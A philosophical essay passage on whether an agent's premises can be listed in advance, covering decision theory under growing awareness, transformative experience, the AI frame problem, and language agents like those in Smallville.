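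An author who accepts that the code will be incomplete can still try to reduce the gaps. The promise to the apprentice was missing from Mara's list only because nobody had thought it relevant, and another hour's thought might have put it there. But some gaps would remain however long the author worked. Aristotle could not have written a clause about when to switch off a ventilator, because he had no idea that ventilators would ever exist.

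## Deciding among possibilities and values not yet conceived, 1954–2026

Decision theory also has trouble with ventilators. In its usual form, the theory assumes that a person making a choice starts with a complete list of everything that might turn out to be the case. Leonard Savage, an American statistician, gave the theory this form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954, revised 1972).

In Savage's example, your wife has just broken five good eggs into a bowl, and you offer to finish making the omelette. You must either use or waste a sixth egg, which may be rotten. Savage calls each possible condition of the egg a state, meaning a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person choosing, and an act assigns one consequence to each state.

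| | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, and five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, and one good egg destroyed | Five-egg omelette |

Once you add a probability for each state and a utility for each consequence, the table determines what to do, because under the theory you should choose the act with the highest expected utility. For this one decision, you can write down a complete list of what you need before touching the egg, and applying it takes only arithmetic.

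Savage considered two ways the table might be incomplete. If you don't know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelette, he says, there are four states, because the egg may be good or rotten and a rotten egg may or may not spoil the rest. You might also wonder what to do if the omelette is ruined. To cover this, Savage replaces "break it into the bowl" with longer acts, such as breaking it into the bowl and having toast if that goes wrong. Ordinary changes of plan can therefore go into the table from the start. But both repairs work only if you have already thought of the problem. Someone who has never heard of salmonella can't add a column for an egg that looks and smells good but makes the family ill.

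### Small worlds

Taken to its limit, Savage's method would have each person consider every possible policy for the rest of their life, in every detail, and choose one now. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous", since nobody could even plan a picnic that way. People instead apply the theory to a "small world" cut out of the large one. Savage could not say how they should choose it, and suspected that the choice depends on judgement and experience and that no complete general principles exist for it. Binmore (2017) complains in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that modern Bayesians ignore this restriction to small worlds and treat the theory as the rational way to make any choice.

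Savage, however, was worried about the size of the task, not about possibilities nobody has conceived. A small world, as he defines it, ignores some distinctions between states but leaves no state out, so the table may have columns that are too broad but is never missing one. "The sixth egg is good" covers every possible history of the universe in which the egg is good, including those in which it carries a disease no one has heard of.

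If a column is too broad, a consequence that looks definite may be very uncertain. Savage imagines a man called Jones who can buy a sedan or a convertible for a thousand dollars, or keep the money. How much Jones will enjoy the convertible depends on whether he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and he may regret buying either car if somebody in his family falls ill. In a small world "the convertible" counts as a consequence, although in the larger world it is more like a gamble.

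This can mislead an observer even about things that are on the list. In the outdoor concert example, an experimenter who assumed the ticket was worth the same to Mara in any weather would put her probability of rain at 0.2 when it was 0.4.

Savage calls a small world a "pseudo-microcosm" if a person's choices in it satisfy all his postulates but may still imply probabilities that differ from those she holds in the larger world. So even if Mara's choices were consistent, her sister could have drawn up the wrong list from them.

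### Why conditioning cannot add a possibility

Decision theorists still generally make Savage's assumption. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes the decision maker as able to list every state that could occur, and says the theory does not cover the "hugely difficult" case of alternatives that nobody has conceived.

Awareness growth is coming to consider a possibility that one had not conceived before. Finding out whether a known possibility is true is a different matter, and Bayesians have a rule for it, called conditioning. If Mara learns E, her new probability for any proposition X should be

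P(X and E) / P(E)

where P stands for her old probabilities. Conditioning removes the possibilities that E excludes and scales up the rest until they add up to 1. It never puts in a new one.

Suppose that after the doctor's news Mara sees two ways for her father to get help in the mornings. She gives a probability of 0.6 to hiring a carer and 0.4 to her brother taking him in. It has not occurred to her that her cousin might move in, so she has no old probability for that to put into the formula. Setting it to 0 would not help, because conditioning on anything to which she gave a positive probability would leave it at 0, and conditioning on the cousin moving in would require dividing by 0.

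Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of awareness growth. Suppose you know that tonight's film at the cinema will be in French or German and will be either a thriller or a comedy. If you then realise that the dialogue might be easy or hard to follow, you split each of your four possibilities in two, which the paper calls refinement. If you instead realise that the film might be a drama, you add a French drama and a German drama to the original four, which the paper calls expansion.

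### Keeping the old ratios

In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010), a working paper published as an article in 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for both kinds of discovery. They construct the states from the acts and consequences a person knows about, rather than taking them as given. A state assigns a consequence to each act, so two acts and two consequences give 2² = 4 states. If the person discovers a third consequence, there are 3² = 9. Columbus made this sort of discovery, since he had presumably considered reaching India, turning back and drowning, but not finding a new continent. If the person discovers a third act instead, there are 2³ = 8 states, because each of the original four splits in two.

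Their rule is that the old possibilities keep their ratios. If P⁺ stands for the person's probabilities after the discovery, then for any two old possibilities A and B that she did not rule out,

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

If Mara decides there is a 0.5 chance that her cousin will move in, her probability of hiring a carer falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and her probability that her brother will take her father in falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Hiring a carer is still one and a half times as likely as her brother taking her father in. The rule is conditioning in reverse, because if she then learns that her cousin can't come, conditioning restores the original probabilities.

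This rule can be written on Tuesday for possibilities that nobody thinks of until Thursday, which is what Mara's list seems to need, but Mara has to get the 0.5 from somewhere else. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) points out that the rule does not fully determine the new probabilities, and adds an assumption to narrow them down. A discovery may also rule out something the person had thought possible. For example, the cousin might mention that Mara's brother has already refused. Karni, with Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), extended the theory to such discoveries.

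Who raises a new possibility can also matter. If the new firm's recruiter tells Mara that her present firm might be sold, which had never occurred to her, she should ask why he is telling her. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), which is about contracts between parties who are aware of different things, notes that one party may make the other aware of new possibilities for strategic reasons. It therefore applies the rule only to the types of opponent that the party made aware still cannot rule out.

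### The singer and the coin

Mahtani (2020) raises a more basic objection in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, describing two cases, at most one of which the rule can get right.

In one example, you are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear somebody singing in the shower. You give the landlord and Bob a probability of 0.5 each. Bob is the only tenant you know of, so you also give 0.5 to the singer's being a tenant. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. If the old ratios have to stay the same, "Bob" and "a tenant" must remain equally likely, which leaves 0 for the other tenant even though you now think there might be one. It would be more sensible to keep Bob and the landlord equally likely and take a little probability from each for the other tenant.

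In the other case, someone is about to toss a fair coin. You think the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads, tails and the lion a probability of 0.5 each. Then you find out that some coins have Stonehenge on the back. All the probability for Stonehenge should come from the lion, because a fair coin does not become less likely to land heads when there are two possible pictures on the other side. If you took a little from both heads and the lion, as you did with the landlord and Bob, heads would fall below 0.5.

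| | Before | After (for example) |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Other tenant | not considered | 0.2 |
| Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tails with a lion | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Tails with Stonehenge | not considered | 0.1 |

The two cases have the same numbers and logical structure before the discovery, yet they call for different responses. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction is likely to save the rule.

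She thinks the missing information lies in attitudes you already had towards possibilities you had never consciously considered. You will be only mildly surprised to hear of another tenant if the flat looks like communal housing and this is your first visit, but astonished if you have stayed there many times and know both men well. You had not thought of another tenant in either case, so the difference must come from your prior state of mind.

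This explanation is plausible, and it favours the view that premises can be fixed in advance. If Mara was already disposed on Tuesday to find some surprises more credible than others, somebody who knew her well enough could have written those dispositions down. But there would be a great many of them, and it is hard to see how that person could describe Mara's disposition towards a possibility that they had not thought of either. Mahtani also leaves open whether her account covers radically new concepts.

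Steele and Stefánsson give a simpler counterexample. Your partner said she would be working late, but you see her going into your best friend's house and become convinced that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. You had not thought of this, and it makes an affair less likely compared with their just being good friends. The new possibility bears on the old ones as evidence would, so the ratio of their probabilities should change.

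They think the rule holds only where a new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison between the old ones. That seems right, but it doesn't much help someone writing a list in advance. To check whether the party is irrelevant, you have to consider how likely an affair and a friendship would be if there were a party, and you can't do that until you have thought of the party.

Some defenders of the rule might say that these are two events, a growth in awareness that preserves the ratios, followed by an ordinary change of mind. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing happens at the second stage to explain why you change your mind. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) instead argues that people first revise their view of what is possible and then extend their beliefs to the new possibilities, and that Mahtani's cases show the need for a theory of the first stage. This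 is promising, because the singer and coin cases do seem to differ in how the new possibility fits among the old ones. Another tenant is another person who might be singing, but another picture doesn't add a way for the coin to land.

Economists have loosened the rule as well. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) combines it with conditioning, so that a person can become aware of something and learn from it at the same time. In *Dynamic Awareness* (2020), Halpern and Piermont propose a model in which people can reason about their own lack of awareness and may become less certain after a discovery because they do not know how to interpret it.

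The philosopher Richard Pettigrew doubts that there is one correct rule for changing your beliefs when your awareness grows. Several arguments about how to respond to evidence all support the same rule, conditioning. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* (2024), he applies those arguments to awareness growth, finds that they no longer agree, and concludes that rationality constrains people much less in this case. If he is right, Mara and a colleague could have the same beliefs on Tuesday, hear about the cousin on Thursday, and reasonably end up with different probabilities, so a complete list of Mara's beliefs on Tuesday would not settle what she should believe on Friday.

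### Something she has not thought of

One remedy is to end every list with "something I have not thought of", which philosophers call a catch-all. A catch-all closes the list by covering whatever is missing, so it never turns out to be false, whereas the line that closed Mara's list, "and nothing else matters to this decision", would be false if anything were missing.

A catch-all also turns every expansion into a refinement. "Something else" always included Mara's cousin, and on Thursday Mara learns to distinguish that possibility from the rest. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024), de Canson similarly argues that awareness growth consists in getting better at drawing distinctions, and that orthodox Bayesianism is well suited to describing it. This view fits Savage's small worlds, which omit some distinctions but no possibilities.

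Steele and Stefánsson object that to understand "everything else", a person would have to grasp all the possibilities beyond those she knows, which she can't do. They accept that people may think, more vaguely, that they have probably overlooked something, but doubt that rationality requires everyone to think so. This vaguer thought seems to be all that a cautious person needs. Mara can suspect that she has missed some possibilities without surveying them all, just as a proofreader can suspect that misprints remain without knowing where they are.

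The harder problem is what to do with the catch-all once it is on the list. Mara needs to give it a probability, and here her past may help. If something she had not foreseen upset two of her last ten big decisions, 0.2 is a reasonable guess. She also needs to know how good each choice would be if the catch-all came true. Suppose that, as far as she can foresee, taking the job is worth 6 and staying is worth 4. Let a be the value of taking the job if something unforeseen happens, and s the value of staying. The expected values are then

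taking the job: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2a = 4.8 + 0.2a
staying: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2s = 3.2 + 0.2s

Staying is better only if s exceeds a by more than 8. If Mara treats the unforeseen as equally good or bad whichever option she chooses, the catch-all makes no difference to her decision. Otherwise, her decision can depend on the gap between a and s, which she has almost no basis for estimating.

In Karni and Vierø's (2016) theory, a person chooses as if she had a probability of discovering unknown consequences and a utility for consequences that she can't describe and that may not exist. This makes it coherent to have such numbers, but somebody still has to decide what they are.

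Still, a catch-all can be useful when some choices work out better than others after a surprise. Mara might ask the new firm for a six-month trial, or let her flat rather than sell it, because being able to come back would help in many of the futures she can't describe. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models people who, like her, know they may be overlooking some causal connections but cannot say which. Without a catch-all, its agents act as if their present beliefs covered every possibility, even after repeated surprises. Adding one can therefore make a person more careful. But a list that contains a catch-all is sufficient only if it also contains a and s, and nobody knew on Tuesday what to write for those.

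### Not knowing what an experience would be like

Mara may also think of a possibility but be unable to say how much it would matter to her. For example, she could stay and look after her father herself in the mornings. She has never looked after anyone who was losing their memory, and doing so might change her.

The American philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices like this in *Transformative Experience* (2014). An experience is epistemically transformative if people can't know what it is like until they have it, such as tasting durian for the first time. It is personally transformative if it changes what they most care about. Having a first child is often both. Paul argues that people can't make such choices rationally in the way they would like to, by imagining what each life would be like for them and choosing the one they value more. Mara can't imagine the mornings with her father well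 enough to value them. Even if she could, she would judge them by her present values, which the experience might replace. Williams counted imagination as part of deliberation, but in Paul's cases people lack the experience they would need to imagine the outcomes well.

The most common objection is that Mara can ask other people. Suppose half of those who have looked after a parent in similar circumstances rate that time at 8 and the other half rate it at 2. If she has no idea which half she would belong to, its expected value for her is 5. Decision theory can treat her uncertainty about her own future utility like any other uncertainty. Paul replies that somebody who chose only on this basis would be setting aside her own point of view on a very personal matter.

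The objection is reasonable, since people rely on others' reports when they choose a medical treatment and nobody thinks they are being untrue to themselves. But it is weaker if the experience changes people's values. Those who now rate caring at 8 may do so because caring has changed what they want, and Mara can't learn from their reports whether to judge by their standards or by her current ones.

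Paul suggests that people can choose based on whether they want to discover what a new life would be like and who they would become. Mara might have a settled view about how much she values that kind of discovery, and she could put it on her list as a fixed starting point at a higher level. But it would not help her much on Friday. If looking after her father and designing bridges would both be new to her, a love of discovery gives her no reason to prefer either.

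### Trying to care about something new

In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard objects to treating such changes as the result of one big decision, because people usually come to love something gradually, by working at it. Her example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to learn to love classical music. The student doesn't love it yet, or she wouldn't need the class. She also isn't there just for a good grade, since then she would have no reason to keep listening after the course ended.

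Callard calls the student's reasons "proleptic", meaning that they anticipate a value the student only partly grasps. She can say that she would like to be the sort of person who goes to concerts, but she knows this is not really why music is worth loving, and hopes to understand better later. Callard thinks the student's efforts should be judged by the standards of the person she is trying to become. If Callard is right, Mara could be guided by a value that nobody could accurately list among her present ones, because she would consider any description she could now give of it inadequate.

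A defender of Williams will reply that the student already wants to love music. That desire is part of her present motivational set, and she can reason from it to listening to a symphony tonight. An author could write it down, so aspiration would still start from a fixed end, though at a higher level. This reply is strong if the aim is to predict or explain what the student does, but weaker if the aim is to advise her, because "wants to love music" does not specify what would count as succeeding. At the start she may think loving music means recognising famous tunes, and later see that it doesn't.

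In this respect aspiration is like specifying a vague end, except that Callard's student is trying to see something she is not free to settle as she likes. This strengthens Callard's position against Williams, but weakens it against someone trying to list an agent's premises in advance. If there is something to see, the student's teacher may already see it and could describe much of what she is trying to learn. Callard does not defend a fixed starting point in the student's own attitudes at any level.

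### Averaging over past and future selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew defends a method of choosing that can stay fixed while a person's values change. He treats a person at different times rather like a group of people who disagree. To evaluate an outcome, the person takes a weighted average of how much their past, present and future selves would value it, and then chooses by expected utility.

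For simplicity, we can leave out Mara's past selves and suppose that she is certain how each choice would turn out. She now values designing bridges at 8 and looking after her father at 4. She would later value designing bridges at 7 if she went to the new firm, and looking after her father at 9 if she stayed.

| | Designing bridges | Looking after her father |
|---|---|---|
| Present self 0.5, future self 0.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
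| Present self 0.25, future self 0.75 | 7.25 | 7.75 |

Mara should take the job if the weights are equal, and stay if the future gets more weight. The calculation also assumes that a 9 on one possible future self's scale represents more value than a 7 on another's. Utility has no natural unit or zero point, so she would need something to make the scales comparable, such as two outcomes she expects always to value as she does now.

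The main difficulty is how to choose the weights. Pettigrew leaves people a good deal of freedom here, but Mara's view of the weights may also change. After a year with her father, she may think that her earlier self, who cared so much about bridges, deserved less weight. She could average her different views about the weights, but then she would need weights for those views. At some point she has to use weights that she has not reached by averaging, and her later selves may reject them.

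Someone could still put a fixed set of weights on Mara's list, which would give it a fixed rule for dealing with changes in her values. But applying the rule would also require the 9, which represents how Mara would feel after a year she has not lived through. Her sister could make a fair guess at that number by talking to people who have looked after a parent, whereas the first people to have a cochlear implant had nobody to ask.

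## Machines whose premises are written down, 1969–2026

Mara's sister has to work out what Mara believes and wants, but a machine's designers can type in its beliefs and goals. Many early researchers in artificial intelligence hoped to build reasoning machines this way, storing sentences of formal logic and having a program deduce from them what to do. In *A critique of pure reason*, McDermott (1987) recalls that Patrick Hayes called in 1978 for an all-out effort to write down commonsense knowledge in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not".

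Hayes already knew of one obstacle. In 1969 he and John McCarthy had tried to prove that a person could get into conversation with somebody by looking up a telephone number and dialling it. Their premises did not imply that the person would still have a telephone after looking up the number, so they had to add that as a premise to complete the proof. They used the term "frame problem" for the need to state what an action leaves unchanged, as well as what it changes, when describing it in logic.

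The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates the problem with two rules: painting an object gives it the new colour, and moving an object puts it in the new place. Suppose someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The rules imply that it is now in the garden, but not that it is blue, because they don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour. The designer can add that moving leaves colour alone and that painting leaves position alone. But M actions and N properties require nearly M × N such statements, so 100 actions and 1,000 properties require close to 100,000, almost all of them too obvious for anyone to think of making.

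It would be shorter to say once that everything stays as it was unless there is reason to think it changed. Ordinary deductive logic cannot express this rule, because new information can overturn the rule's conclusions, while adding premises never invalidates a deduction. Logicians therefore developed "nonmonotonic" logics, in which adding a premise can remove a conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, three influential papers on them appeared in 1980.

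### The loaded gun

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried these logics on a very simple story, which became known as the Yale shooting problem. (They published a longer version in 1987.) A man is alive. Somebody loads a gun, waits for a while, and shoots him. The premises are:

1. The man is alive at the start.
2. After somebody loads the gun, it is loaded.
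3. If somebody shoots the man with a loaded gun, he is dead afterwards, and the shooting counts as abnormal with respect to his being alive.
4. A fact that is true before an event is still true after it, unless the event is abnormal with respect to that fact.

In one of the logics, McCarthy's circumscription, the program assumes that something is abnormal only when it has to. It should then conclude that the gun stays loaded during the wait and that the man dies. But the premises also allow a different sequence of events.

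| | Intended story | Unintended story |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | Dead | Alive |
| The only abnormality | Shooting ends the man's life | Waiting unloads the gun |

Each story contains one unavoidable abnormality. The logic provides no reason to prefer either story, so the program may conclude only what is true in both. It can conclude that the man is alive until the shot, but not whether he is alive after it. Hanks and McDermott found the same result in the two other logics they tried.

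Yoav Shoham proposed preferring stories in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. This gives the right answer, since the shooting comes after the wait, and Vladimir Lifschitz modified circumscription to express the same preference. Hanks and McDermott thought that the conclusion now came from the preference, that the logic was only a way of writing it down, and that the preference would give the wrong answer if several years passed before the shot. Henry Kautz described another bad case, in which you park your car in the morning and find it gone in the evening. Shoham's preference implies that the thief took it at the last possible moment.

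Later researchers found better methods. In 1991 Raymond Reiter proposed writing one complete statement for each property, such as:

The gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action was loading it, or it was already loaded and the action was not unloading it.

If a program is told that only loading or unloading changes whether a gun is loaded, it can conclude that the gun stays loaded during a wait and that firing it afterwards kills the man. A designer with 1,000 properties needs about 1,000 statements of this kind, one for each property, instead of nearly 100,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the narrow frame problem as "more-or-less solved", although a full solution also has to cover simultaneous actions and indirect effects.

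Reiter's method saves space because of the words "only if", which rule out any other way for the gun to become loaded or unloaded. They work like the line "and nothing else matters to this decision" at the end of Mara's list. A similar statement about colour might say that an object changes colour only if somebody paints it, which would be false as soon as somebody moved an object into a pot of paint.

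In some domains, a program can safely assume that its records are complete. If it searches an airline's database and finds no direct flight from Detroit to Bologna, it can answer that there isn't one. Computer scientists call this the closed-world assumption, and it works here because the airline decides which flights it runs and records them all. The assumption isn't safe for a list of what will matter to Mara on Friday, because nobody decides that in advance.

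### Three robots and a bomb

A machine may have all the right premises and still fail to use them. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), Dennett imagines a robot called R1 whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out of the room to save the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had this fact in its memory but had not inferred that the bomb would come out with the battery.

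The designers build a second robot, R1D1, which deduces the side effects of whatever it plans to do. It proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes as the robot is starting a proof about how often the wheels will turn. The designers then teach a third robot, R2D1, to tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant consequences to a list of things to ignore, until the bomb explodes.

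The robots had all the premises they needed. Like Mara when she saw the apprentice's practice papers, they had to notice which of the things they knew mattered, and to do it before the bomb exploded.

Dennett calls this "everyone's problem" because people have to solve it too. Making a turkey sandwich at midnight requires knowing that mayonnaise does not dissolve knives and that beer is no longer in the bottle once it is in the glass. He thinks people know trillions of such things. They can't store each one as a separate sentence or deduce them all from a few axioms. Yet they would change their plan at once if somebody mentioned that the turkey was poisoned.

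He also suggests why philosophers had not noticed the problem. They describe ideas by what they mean, and assume that an idea will have the effects that make sense given its meaning. A child stops taking cookies because her parents spank her whenever she tries, and she now connects cookies with pain. This doesn't explain why the idea of pain makes her stop instead of spin round on one foot. Spinning would be absurd, but somebody who wants to build a child has to explain how to prevent it. A sentence on a list likewise has no effect until something reads it and responds sensibly. This was easy to overlook with Mara's own list, because Mara read it herself.

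Lormand (1998) holds in *Frame Problem* that the objections philosophers discuss under this name are only superficially related to the original problem. He is right that they differ, since Reiter's statements about guns would not have helped R2D1. An obvious way for programmers to avoid R2D1's mistake is to update only the facts that an action directly concerns. Drew McDermott called this the "sleeping dog" strategy. But it can bring back R1's mistake. If a robot takes a cup with a spoon in it out of a cupboard and updates only the cup's position, it will still believe that the spoon is in the cupboard.

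### Whether anything can bear on anything

Jerry Fodor, who later attacked holism about content with Lepore, argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that a different kind of holism makes ordinary thinking very hard to explain. He contrasted thinking with perception, which draws on only some of what a person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, one line still looks longer than the other to someone who knows they are equal. But people deciding what to believe seem able to draw on anything they know.

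Fodor said that fixing belief is "isotropic", meaning that any fact a person knows could turn out to be relevant to any question. For example, Mara might learn from an article about steel prices that the new firm is unlikely to win many bridge contracts. He also called it "Quinean", meaning that how well a belief is supported depends on features of the whole system of beliefs, such as its simplicity. Assuming that her manager dislikes her might simplify Mara's beliefs if it explained a dozen odd incidents, but complicate them if he had just promoted her.

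Fodor's evidence was mainly an analogy with science, where confirmation holism is widely accepted. He concluded that nobody had a computational theory of such thinking or much idea of how to get one. Computers are good at following rules that depend on a sentence's form, but form alone doesn't show how much a sentence would simplify everything else.

The difficulty for a machine is knowing what to look for, rather than how much information it has to search. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second. But someone has to think of searching for them together. A better objection is that the analogy with science exaggerates what one person does. Mara has only until Friday, whereas scientists have had centuries to find unexpected connections. Any fact she knows could be relevant, but she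 will probably consider only a few and overlook the article about steel.

That suggests rough rules of thumb, or heuristics, might be enough. People often fail to foresee the consequences of what they do even when they have all the information they need, as beginners at chess do. If people do not solve the problem either, a machine need not solve it to be as intelligent as they are. Fodor replied that heuristics do not remove the problem, because someone still has to say how they determine what to consider.

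Fodor is right that "use heuristics" is not yet an explanation. But a person can limit what she considers even if no one has a principle for where to set the limit. Evolution and experience may have given people habits of attention that usually work, which would explain why they respond to news of poisoned turkey but still lock their keys in the car. A machine might acquire such habits through training. It would then be fairly good at noticing what matters, but its designers would not have a list of what is relevant to what.

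Fodor also objected to the assumption that most facts stay the same after an action. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is on. Switching off the fridge then changes a fact about every particle in the universe. Nobody would put fridgeons in a robot's database, and a designer could easily describe what the switch does to them. But the example shows that how much an action changes depends on which properties one describes, and designers choose those properties before the machine starts to reason.

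### Beliefs or skills in the background

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, had criticised AI since the 1960s. In *Holism and Hermeneutics* (1980), he distinguished two views about what people rely on when they understand something. Theoretical holists, among whom he included Quine and Davidson, think people rely on further beliefs. Practical holists, such as Heidegger and the later Wittgenstein, think beliefs make sense only against a background of skills and shared practices, which are not themselves beliefs.

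One of Dreyfus's examples is how far apart people stand when they talk. They stand closer to a friend than to a stranger, closer in a noisy room, and further away from somebody with a cold. Few people learned a rule for this, and anyone who tried to write one down would need more rules about what counts as noisy and who counts as a friend.

If theoretical holism is right, a list of Mara's premises may have to be extremely long, but anything missing from it is the kind of thing that could be added. If practical holism is right, even an endless list of beliefs, desires and values would be incomplete, because part of what guides Mara is none of these.

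Dreyfus also argued that rules for relevance lead to a regress. When the robot takes the cup, it exposes the shelf, which matters if it is cleaning the cupboard but not if it is making tea. The designer can write a rule for each context, but the robot then has to recognise which context it is in, which requires knowing which features of the situation are relevant. Dreyfus wrote that "the AI worker is faced with a regress of contexts". He thought people escape the regress because at some point they respond to the situation without consulting a rule. He also thought AI had succeeded only in areas like chess, where the designers knew in advance everything that could be relevant.

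A skill might consist of rules that a person follows without being aware of them. With enough film of people talking, a researcher could perhaps find a formula that predicts how far apart they stand, but people might not use that formula, just as a thrown ball doesn't use the equation that describes its path. Dreyfus's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that skills are hidden beliefs, but not a reason to doubt that a machine could have skills.

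Large language models are machines of roughly that kind. Their makers train a neural network to continue enormous amounts of text by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts the text well. Nobody writes rules for what is relevant to what. A recent model will readily generate the answer that pulling the wagon out of the room brings the bomb too. That alone is weak evidence, because the model's training text almost certainly included Dennett's story, but such models also handle many new stories of the same sort. Their success is evidence against the claim that no computer could deal with open-ended relevance even moderately well. It does not show that writing all the premises down would work, because the models' behavior depends mostly on the weights.

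### Goals written in English

Language agents are programs that combine written premises with a trained network. They store goals, memories and plans as ordinary sentences and use a language model to act on them. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) discusses the agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues made in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent starts with a paragraph about its job, relationships and goals. The program adds a sentence to the agent's file for everything the agent observes. It also regularly prompts the language model to draw general conclusions from important memories and to plan the agent's day, and adds these conclusions and plans to the file.

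The file soon becomes long, so the program must choose which memories to give the model. Park and colleagues scored each memory for how recent it was, how important the model had rated it, and how similar it was to the current topic, then added the three scores. Suppose Mara had an agent of this kind make her decision. With made-up scores between 0 and 1, two of its memories might compare like this.

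| Memory | Recency | Importance | Similarity to "job offer" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rents in the new city are rising. | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| I promised to see the apprentice through his exams. | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

If only memories that score above 1.5 reach the model, it will decide without the promise, even though the promise is in the file. The score is a rough substitute for situational appreciation, and it fails when something matters but doesn't resemble the topic. Park and colleagues used GPT-3.5. The models of 2026 can take in far more text at once, so a programmer could give the model the whole file. The model's weights would then determine whether the promise affected the decision.

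Another tradition aims to record how attitudes are connected as well as what they are. It began with the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on belief, desire and intention in the 1980s. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) offers a standard format for such records. It covers which beliefs led to a desire, which desire an intention fulfils, what justifies an attitude, and when the attitude began and ended. Attitudes that depend on one another can evidently still be stored in a database. But the format records only that a belief led to a desire, and a person or another system has to judge whether it should have.

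Supplying a starting text is therefore easy, and programmers do it every day, but the text may not determine what the system goes on to believe, want and do. Suppose we give Mara's items A to F to two agents that run on different language models, and then show both the doctor's message. One might turn the job down while the other accepts it and plans a monthly visit. If so, the shared text did not determine the decision. Each agent might also change its answer from one day to the next, whereas a program applying a fixed rule to the six items would not.

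The text, the weights, the rest of the program and any random numbers it uses together determine how an agent will respond to each message. But the weights, like a description of somebody's neurons, are not a list of beliefs, desires and values. So the agent's behavior can be fixed in advance even if its premise set is not.

In Smallville, the starting text for one agent, Isabella, did not fix what she wanted. She began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. Park and colleagues report that other agents suggested all sorts of events for it, including a Shakespeare reading, and that she rarely refused. When the researchers later asked her whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it, though her starting text didn't mention this interest. They suspected that the model's training had made all the agents too agreeable.

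### Whether the sentences are beliefs and desires

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, on most leading theories, Isabella does want things. They suggest that an agent believes something if its file contains a sentence to that effect, and desires something if the file contains a sentence beginning "You desire that".

On theories like Stalnaker's, which define belief and desire partly by each other, nobody can check a single sentence in the file alone. But one can check them together. Suppose that Isabella's file contains:

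B. The party is at the café at five.
D. You desire that the party goes well.

Together these should lead Isabella to invite people to the café at five. If we change "five" to "six" in B, the invitations should change too. If we replace D with a desire to avoid parties, she should stay away from the café at five. A sentence functions as a belief or a desire if it affects what she does in this way, in combination with the others. Belief and desire are defined in terms of each other, but the definitions are no more circular than two equations with two unknowns, which can be solved together.

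Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reach the same conclusion from theories that require something inside the agent to represent what it believes. Fodor held that beliefs and desires must have content that can be true or false, have effects, and mostly behave as everyday psychology expects. The sentences in the file seem to meet all three conditions, and the agents' "language of thought is English". The argument is weaker on theories that tie belief or desire to conscious experience. For instance, an agent without experiences would be at most a borderline believer on Eric Schwitzgebel's theory.

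One objection is that this makes it too easy to have a mind. A novelist could give her characters definite beliefs and desires and work out at each step what they would do, and some philosophers think companies such as Microsoft have beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer by comparing these cases to a puppet. The puppeteer's thoughts about the puppet's movements explain everything the puppet does, so it has no beliefs of its own. Similarly, the novelist's thoughts about her characters explain what they do, and a lawyer's thoughts about Microsoft explain why it sues.

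This answer may exclude Isabella as well. Perhaps the language model is like the novelist, producing Isabella's behaviour by representing what someone like her would do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could reply that a language model has no mental states of its own, and they do doubt that a model without a file has desires stable enough to make it an agent. But a model might have beliefs without desires. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy the main philosophical conditions for having internal representations, but find the evidence inconclusive on whether they are disposed to act.

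Another objection uses a machine that Ned Block imagined in 1981. It holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an unimaginably large table. If such a table replaced the language model, Isabella would behave exactly as before, yet few people would say that a table believes anything. Isabella's behaviour is therefore not enough, and it also matters how the model arrives at it. This is a problem for theories that consider only behaviour, though less of one for theories that also require the right internal processes. (Other critics, such as Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, object mainly to the further claim that such agents can have wellbeing.)

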